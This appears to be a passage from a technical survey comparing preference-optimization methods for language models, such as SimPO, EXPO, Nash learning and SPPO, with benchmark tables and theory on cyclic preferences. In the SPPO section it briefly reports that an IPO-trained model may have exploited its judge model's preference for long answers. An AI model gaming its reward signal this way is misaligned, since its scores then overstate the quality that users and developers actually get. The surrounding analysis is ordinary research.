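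In their test of a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, against 40.0% for DPO and 36.5% for ORPO. A version that replaced the reference with a uniform distribution, so that its score was log π, reached 47.5%. Results on chat are less favorable. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column comes from *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used training pairs labeled by a stronger reward model.

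| Method | Mistral 7B base (Meng) | Llama 3 8B Instruct (Meng) | Llama 3 8B Instruct (Jang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 26.9% | 32.6% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 28.5% | 35.7% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 33.1% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 40.3% | 46.6% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 44.7% | 50.7% |

SLiC-HF and ORPO also lack a reference model and do worse than DPO, so removing the reference does not explain why SimPO does better. SimPO's lead also depends on the test. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, SimPO scored 31.2% and DPO 30.9% in Jang and colleagues' style-adjusted results for the models in the last column.

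### One number per response

If a loss depends on a comparison only through s(x, w) − s(x, l), where s is computed from one response at a time, then training fits a scalar, whether it is called a reward, a log-probability or log-odds. The differences in s must sum to zero around any cycle of responses, as IPO's log-ratio margins must.

This argument covers SimPO's entire loss and the preference terms of SLiC-HF and ORPO, as well as DPO, IPO and CPL. The supervised terms in SLiC-HF and ORPO depend on the log-probability of a single text, so they can't represent a cycle either. The argument doesn't cover KTO, which doesn't use pairs, but KTO fits its scalar directly to the labels.

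Dropping the reference model can change how contradictory data affects the policy. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equally often, DPO and IPO return the reference policy. SimPO's loss is lowest when all three responses have the same average log-probability, so training changes the policy unless those averages were already equal. SLiC-HF's preference term is the same for all policies in which no winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by more than δ.

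Each method's policy also exactly maximizes its own score under a suitable penalty. Every score above rises with π(y | x) when the response and the reference stay fixed, and the penalty is the area under that curve from zero to π(y | x), summed over all responses. Apart from a constant, this penalty is β times the KL divergence for DPO and for KTO's βr, and negative entropy for SLiC-HF. ORPO's penalty has no standard name. None of the four methods is therefore reward-free in the fourth sense, although only SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank version requires a separate scoring or ranking model.

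In their method, IRPO, Jang and colleagues derive SimPO's margin from a KL-penalized objective. They treat the preferred responses as samples from an unknown winning policy and the rejected ones as samples from a losing policy. They use the winning policy as the reference and reduce the reward for responses that the losing policy is likely to produce. The result is SimPO's loss without length normalization, but with a separate margin for each pair, equal to β times the difference between the two responses' values of log(π_win/π_lose).

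IRPO estimates that ratio by training a discriminator, a network that predicts whether a single response was a winner. When winners and losers are independent, the logarithm of this ratio is exactly the Bradley–Terry reward, by the formula Pukdee and colleagues proved. IRPO thus removes the reference model but adds what is in effect a reward model. With length normalization, it scored 52.3% in the setting of the table's last column, slightly above SimPO, but on the Mistral base model it scored 17.8% and SimPO scored 21.8%.

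### Explicit preference optimization

*Explicit Preference Optimization* attributes DPO's problems to the step that expresses the reward in terms of the policy. Its ideal policy π* generates responses in proportion to how often people prefer them. If people prefer response w to response l 70% of the time, π* generates w seven times for every three times it generates l.

The paper's first objection is that DPO can make an already ideal policy worse. Theorem 3.1 covers every loss that compares an increasing function of π/πref for the two responses, including DPO and IPO. Suppose the reference is ideal on one prompt but not on another, and the preference for w over l is 70% on both. The loss then has the same optimal change in the ratio of w's probability to l's for both prompts, so any change that improves the policy on the second prompt must make it worse on the first.

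The second objection is that DPO and IPO put all the probability on the best response as β approaches zero, instead of approaching π*. Theorem 3.6 shows that no member of the family can both approach π* as β approaches zero and return the reference model as β approaches infinity. Hu and colleagues had raised a third objection in their 2024 paper, that DPO's formula for the reward no longer strictly holds once developers stop training early or limit the weights.

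EXPO offers two losses. The first is

log[1 + π(l | x)/π(w | x)] + λ · KL(πref ‖ π)

The KL divergence is reversed, as in the penalty that Fisch and colleagues added to DPO, so training needs samples only from the reference. The second loss is a squared error:

[P_π(w ≻ l) − λP_ref(w ≻ l) − (1 − λ)]²

Here P_π(w ≻ l) is π(w | x)/[π(w | x) + π(l | x)], and P_ref is the same fraction for the reference model. By Proposition 4.1, individual labels can replace the true share of people who prefer w, much as in IPO. The loss is then lowest when P_π equals λ times P_ref plus (1 − λ) times the true share.

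The table gives the best probability of w when w and l are the only responses and people prefer w 70% of the time. EXPO's figures are for the squared loss.

| πref(w) | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | EXPO, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.9999 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.9998 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.998 | 0.58 |

EXPO leaves the first policy unchanged and moves the others toward 70%. If everyone preferred w, the target for an even reference would be 90%, so the log-probability gap would stay finite. Propositions 4.2 and 4.3 prove that both EXPO losses preserve a reference that is already ideal and that varying λ moves the optimum between π* and the reference.

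RLHF with a perfect explicit reward model gives the same figures as DPO in the table. The first two objections therefore apply to the KL-penalized objective itself, and making the reward explicit would not resolve them. They also matter only if the goal is to match proportions. RLHF aims to produce preferred responses more often than the reference model does, even where the reference model is already good.

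In a toy test with three responses and a very small λ, EXPO converged to π*, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on one response, as the theory predicts. When Pythia 2.8B was trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, both EXPO losses beat DPO, IPO, SimPO and KTO, with GPT-4o as the judge. For a Llama 3 8B model on AlpacaEval 2, the squared loss had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.3%, against 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO. Without the length adjustment, EXPO and DPO tied at 14.6%. That test didn't include SimPO, which had led DPO by a similar 3.8 points when Meng and colleagues trained from the same starting model.

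EXPO removes the reparameterization but still assumes a scalar reward and fits one. The paper's subtitle, "No need for an implicit reward model", is right about the derivation, which never solves a KL-penalized objective for the reward, and EXPO's score contains no reference model. However, the first term of the first loss equals −log σ[log π(w | x) − log π(l | x)], which is the Bradley–Terry loss with log π as the reward. The squared loss depends on the policy through the same difference. The proofs also assume that π* exists, which requires preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the appendix constructs π* by exponentiating a true reward and normalizing.

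An older method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), has nearly the same form as EXPO's first loss, but its second term trains the model to imitate the preferred responses instead of samples from the reference model. Meng and colleagues describe CPO as using sequence likelihood as a reward. In their tests, it had a lower length-adjusted win rate than DPO in all four settings.

π* is also a doubtful target for a language model, because the model can write an enormous number of poor texts. Suppose there is one good answer and a million poor ones, and people prefer the good answer to each poor one 99.9% of the time. π* then gives the good answer a probability of only about 0.1%. In RLHF, the reference makes most poor texts improbable from the start. EXPO has to rely on its λ term for this, and a test with three responses can't show how large λ would need to be.

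## Methods for preferences that no scalar can represent

Every method so far gives each response one number, so none can represent a cycle in which people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Such a cycle can arise even when every individual is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three responses a, b, c, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b. Then two-thirds prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a.

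*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model. This network reads a prompt and two responses, y and y′, and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. It doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, so it can learn cyclic preferences. Its ideal predictions also don't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, whereas fitted rewards do when the Bradley–Terry model is false. But a preference model doesn't determine which response is best overall, so training needs a different goal.

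### A policy that no other policy beats

Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. Nash learning looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

maximize over π: the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Finding the policy with the highest worst-case win rate is a game in which two players each choose a policy and one player's gain is the other's loss. A policy always ties with itself, so its worst-case win rate can't exceed one half. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that some policy reaches one half, which means no other policy beats it more than half the time. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls this policy the von Neumann winner. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. Voting theorists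 call the same solution a maximal lottery.

Suppose a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 60% of the time, and c beats a 60% of the time.

| Response | vs. a | vs. b | vs. c | Win rate against a uniform opponent | Probability at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 90% | 40% | 0.6 | 1/6 |
| b | 10% | 50% | 60% | 0.4 | 1/6 |
| c | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.5 | 2/3 |

Suppose response a beats b in 90% of comparisons, b beats c in 60%, and c beats a in 60%. A scalar fitted to balanced comparisons ranks responses by win rate, so it puts a first. But a policy that always produces a usually loses to one that always produces c. In a cycle of three, the equilibrium probability of each response is proportional to how far the preference between the other two is from 50%. That distance is 10 percentage points for a, 10 for b, and 40 for c, so the equilibrium policy produces c two-thirds of the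 time. Response a has a high win rate because it usually beats b, which a strong opponent rarely produces.

Against the equilibrium policy, every response wins half the time. For example, a wins with probability 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.5. If a developer used these win rates as the reward, all three responses would score the same, so every policy would be optimal. No other fixed reward makes the mixture the only optimal policy either, because without a penalty, any policy that produces only the top-scoring responses maximizes expected reward, whatever their proportions.

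At least some people would have to make cyclic choices themselves to produce this cycle. Any consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences, so if everyone had one, the three percentages could add up to at most 200%, but here they add up to 210%.

If one response beats every other, the von Neumann winner always produces that response. In Azar and colleagues' example, response 4 beats every other response, but adding copies of response 2 moves response 1 ahead of response 4 in win rate. The von Neumann winner always produces response 4, with or without the copies.

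Munos and colleagues point out that maximizing reward can differ from winning comparisons even when the Bradley–Terry model is exact. Suppose one policy always produces responses with a reward of 0, and another produces responses with a reward of 10 a tenth of the time and −1 otherwise. The second has the higher average reward, 0.1, but people prefer its response only 34% of the time.

They also argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better. In their example, three nearly equal groups of people produce a cycle among three responses. The equilibrium gives each response a probability of about one third, while RLHF without a KL penalty always produces one response, and a small change in group sizes changes which one. Adding the KL penalty removes much of this contrast. If the groups make up about 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the fitted rewards are so close that RLHF with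 β = 1 and a uniform reference gives the three responses probabilities within about two percentage points of one another.

### The scalar that returns with the KL penalty

Nash learning normally penalizes each player for departing from the reference policy. This gives the game a unique equilibrium, which satisfies

π(y) = πref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/β) / Z

where P(y ≻ π) is the win rate of y against the policy itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, an idea from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always.

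The formula matches the RLHF solution with the win rate as the reward, except that π appears on both sides. Offline IPO has the same form, but its opponent μ is fixed. The table compares the two for the cycle above, with the reference and μ both uniform. Each cell lists the values for a, b and c.

| β | Nash policy | Win rates against the Nash policy | Offline IPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36, 0.30, 0.34 | 0.586, 0.388, 0.507 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 |
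| 0.1 | 0.39, 0.13, 0.48 | 0.503, 0.394, 0.526 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.19, 0.15, 0.66 | 0.492, 0.489, 0.505 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| approaching 0 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |

The policy is optimal for a scalar reward under the usual KL penalty, but the policy itself defines that reward. The reward ranks a first at β = 1 and c first at β = 0.1, although the preferences are the same. IPO's scores stay at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 for both values of β.

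Nash learning is reward-free in the third sense, because it doesn't assume that a scalar explains people's choices. With a KL penalty, it isn't fully reward-free in the fourth sense. Like RLHF, it trains a separate model to judge responses, and it samples from the policy during training.

Munos and colleagues find the equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD. At each step, the policy improves against an opponent whose probabilities are a geometric mixture of the current policy's and the reference's. If each response's probability can be set separately, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy is at most 8/[β²(T + 1)] after T steps. The bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps at β = 0.1 and 800,000 at β = 0.01. The guarantee applies to the latest policy, so developers don't have to store earlier ones.

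"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" tests a version of Nash-MD for language models on summarization, with PaLM 2 as the judge. When the opponent was the current policy mixed with a small share of the reference policy, Nash-MD beat an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. Pure self-play, where the opponent is the current policy alone, won 48.9%. Training against the fixed starting model won only 14.8%, which suggests that it helps if the opponent improves along with the policy. All the game-based methods used the same untuned settings, and the paper states that the experiment doesn't establish that Nash learning is better than RLHF.

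### Online IPO as self-play

Offline IPO minimizes a squared loss on a fixed dataset, while Nash learning is formulated as a game. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* shows that Nash learning coincides with online IPO, in which both responses in each pair come from the current policy and a preference model labels them.

Part of the result follows from the formula for IPO's best policy. In online IPO, the opponent μ is the policy itself, so training can converge only to a policy that satisfies the equilibrium formula above.

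The individual updates match too. Both responses in a pair now come from π, so we can average the gradient of the IPO loss over the opponent's response. What remains is proportional to the average over the policy's own responses of

[P(y ≻ π) − β log(π(y)/πref(y))] · ∇ log π(y)

This is the standard reinforcement learning update for a reward of P(y ≻ π) with a KL penalty. The expected update in online IPO therefore has the same direction as the expected update in self-play, which improves a policy against a frozen copy of itself. Online IPO's updates may have less random variation, because each comparison adjusts the probabilities of both responses.

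Online DPO doesn't have this property. The earlier example had two responses, equal starting odds, a 70% preference for w, and β = 1. There, IPO produces w 55% of the time and DPO produces it 70% of the time. Training online changes neither figure, but only 55% is the equilibrium, because the win rates of w and l differ by 0.2 against any opponent. The paper proves that, with two responses, the two methods agree only if people are evenly split.

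The experiments used a 770-million-parameter model that summarized news articles, again with PaLM 2 as the judge. The table shows how often each online method beat reinforcement learning with a reward model.

| Online method | Win rate against reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| IPO | 79.1% |
| IPO with Nash-MD's mixture as the opponent | 77.8% |
| SLiC | 72.8% |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% |
| DPO | 72.7% |

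In direct comparisons, online IPO beat online DPO 60.8% of the time and Nash-MD 62.1% of the time. But aiming for an equilibrium can't account for most of the gain over reinforcement learning, since online DPO doesn't aim for one and did as well as Nash-MD. Part of the gain may come from the fact that all five methods in the table learned from a preference model, while the baseline learned from a reward model.

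### Self-play preference optimization

Wu and colleagues designed self-play preference optimization (SPPO) to approximate the von Neumann winner without a reinforcement learning loop. In round t, the ideal update multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that rises with its win rate against the current policy:

π_new(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z

where η sets the size of the step. This is the IPO solution with the current policy as both the reference and the opponent, and with β = 1/η. SPPO approximates it by minimizing

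[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η · (P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]²

over responses that the current policy wrote. The 1/2 stands in for the normalizing term, which would be expensive to estimate. Unlike DPO and IPO, which control only the gap between two responses, SPPO sets a target for each response, raising its probability if it wins more than half the time and lowering it otherwise. Wu and colleagues state that the win rate is "exactly the reward SPPO aims to maximize".

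Their Theorem 4.1 proves that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the von Neumann winner, but the last policy may not. In the cycle above, with equal starting probabilities and very small steps, the probability of c keeps swinging between 33% and 91%, although its average over time is two-thirds. In practice, Wu and colleagues ran three rounds and used the last policy.

Mistral 7B was trained on prompts from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, the current policy generated five responses, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. The table shows the model's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which started at 17.1%.

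| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |

A publicly released model trained with three rounds of DPO and the same preference model scored 26.4%, so SPPO's lead over a well-tuned alternative may be about two points. With Llama 3 8B, SPPO raised the win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%.

These gains probably don't come from handling cycles. When Wu and colleagues estimated each win rate from only the best and worst responses, the final score was 28.3%, almost the same as with all five, even though a single comparison between two responses can't reveal a cycle. SPPO was trained to win comparisons judged by PairRM, but the final IPO model beat the final SPPO model when PairRM was the judge. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's preference for long answers. If it did, SPPO's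 result is the more desirable one, since an equilibrium can inherit the biases of the preference model that defines it.

### Giving each response a vector

A preference model that reads two responses at once needs 120 comparisons to cover every pair among 16 responses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, process each response once and give it a vector instead of a number. With two-dimensional vectors v = (v₁, v₂) for y and v′ = (v′₁, v′₂) for y′, the log-odds of preferring y to y′ are

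s(y ≻ y′) = v₁v′₂ − v₂v′₁

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score, as it should. If every vector has the form (r, 1), the score is r − r′, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Other vectors can represent a cycle. For example, response a could have the vector (1, 0), b the vector (−1, 2.197) and c the vector (0, −0.405). The score of a over b is then 2.197, and the scores of b over c and of c over a are both 0.405. These are the log-odds of 90%, 60% and 60%, so two numbers per response are enough to reproduce the earlier example.

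More complicated preferences may need longer vectors. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of length 2k can represent any pattern of preferences among k responses. Their version for language models, the general preference model (GPM), also rescales the dimensions for each prompt, so a quality such as creativity can count more for some requests than others.

Four datasets built from UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness test whether the general preference model (GPM) can represent cycles. In one, honest responses beat truthful ones, truthful ones beat helpful ones, and helpful ones beat honest ones. The GPM predicted 100% of the preferences in all four datasets. Bradley–Terry reward models scored 50.0% on one dataset and between 61.6% and 62.9% on the others. If the three pairs of a cycle appear equally often in the data, no scalar reward can exceed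 67%, so three of the four reward models came close to the limit. The test shows that the GPM can represent cycles, but it does not measure how often real preferences contain them.

On RewardBench, the GPM beat the Bradley–Terry model by 7.4 percentage points with a 2-billion-parameter base model and by 1.3 with an 8-billion-parameter one, using the best vector length for each. Most RewardBench tasks are a choice between one good and one bad response to a prompt. A scalar could in principle rank every such pair correctly, so the gain probably comes from how the vectors generalize rather than from their ability to represent cyclic preferences.

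Better predictions didn't clearly produce better policies. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model with SPPO and with their own variant, general preference optimization (GPO), which replaces the win rate with the average log-odds. This changes the game's payoffs, so in the cycle above, the equilibrium without a penalty would produce c 73% of the time instead of 67%. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates after three rounds.

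| Judge size and method | Adjusted for length: Bradley–Terry | Adjusted for length: GPM | Unadjusted: Bradley–Terry | Unadjusted: GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 40.0% | 36.1% | 42.1% | 45.6% |
| 2B, GPO | 42.2% | 37.7% | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 8B, SPPO | 42.6% | 39.5% | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| 8B, GPO | 40.4% | 39.0% | 38.6% | 41.5% |

The GPM won every comparison that was not adjusted for length and lost every one that was, probably because its policies wrote answers that were 17% to 65% longer.

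### Are cycles common, or just noise?

The simplest defense of a scalar reward is that real preferences rarely form cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% of the mixtures produced a cycle. Real populations are not random mixtures, so this figure is only a rough guide.

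Cycles in recorded choices are weak evidence that no scalar can represent the preferences, because chance alone can produce them. Suppose people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, choosing A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If a dataset has one label for each of the three pairs, the labels form a cycle about 15% of the time.

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) measured how often models' judgments of long answers form cycles, taking the majority of three runs for each comparison. They counted only cases in which the first two choices implied the third, so a judge choosing at random would contradict itself half the time. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%. These models are no longer current, and the figures are for model judges, not people.

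Some researchers treat such cycles as errors. *ELSPR* (2025) removes them from the data used to train model judges. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) filters out unreliable comparisons before training on a model's feedback. Its guarantees assume that a true ranking exists and that cycles come mainly from random errors. The paper acknowledges that responses with different strengths, such as accuracy and creativity, could produce genuine cycles, which the filter would wrongly remove.

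*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests whether random error is enough to explain the inconsistencies. Seven open models compared every pair among 50 items, many times over, on four topics: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model had one score per item plus independent noise, its preferences would be strongly transitive, apart from sampling error. In nearly every case, the violations were larger than sampling error could explain, and they remained after controls for wording and order. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

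Strong transitivity is a stricter condition than having no cycles. If a model prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 70%, it violates the condition, but a scalar still ranks the three correctly. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent rankings. They estimate that a single ranking was enough in only 8 of the 28 combinations of model and topic.

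The result rules out independent noise as the explanation for the inconsistencies, but an inconsistency can be systematic and still be an error that a developer would not want a policy to preserve. Four of the seven models needed more than one ranking for half-lives, which have a correct order, so any cycle must contain a mistake.

If one response beats all the others, even a genuine cycle among the rest does not change the von Neumann winner, and a scalar can identify that winner by scoring it highest. A scalar fitted to comparisons may still miss it, as the example with copies of response 2 shows. Munos and colleagues note that fitted scores can get the order wrong even when preferences contain no cycles. When the top responses form a cycle, the von Neumann winner is a mixture, and no fixed reward makes that mixture the unique optimum without a KL penalty. None of these studies measured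 how often the top responses form a cycle among those a trained model writes.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, argue for Nash learning without relying on cyclic preferences. They assume that each person has consistent utilities between 0 and 1, but that these utilities differ between people. A person prefers one response to another with probability σ(k × the difference in utility), where a higher k makes the person more likely to choose the response with higher utility. They compare the average utility of a method's policy with the highest average utility that any policy could achieve within the same KL limit.

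In the worst case, the best possible average utility is about k/2 times what Nash learning achieves. Without a KL limit, no method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller factor. At k = 5 the factor is about 2.5, so Nash learning achieves at least 39% of the best possible average utility. For RLHF and DPO, the factor is at least about k without a KL limit and can grow exponentially in k with one. It can even be unbounded if developers don't choose the two responses in each pair independently. These are worst cases, and Nash learning's advantage on ordinary data could be much smaller.
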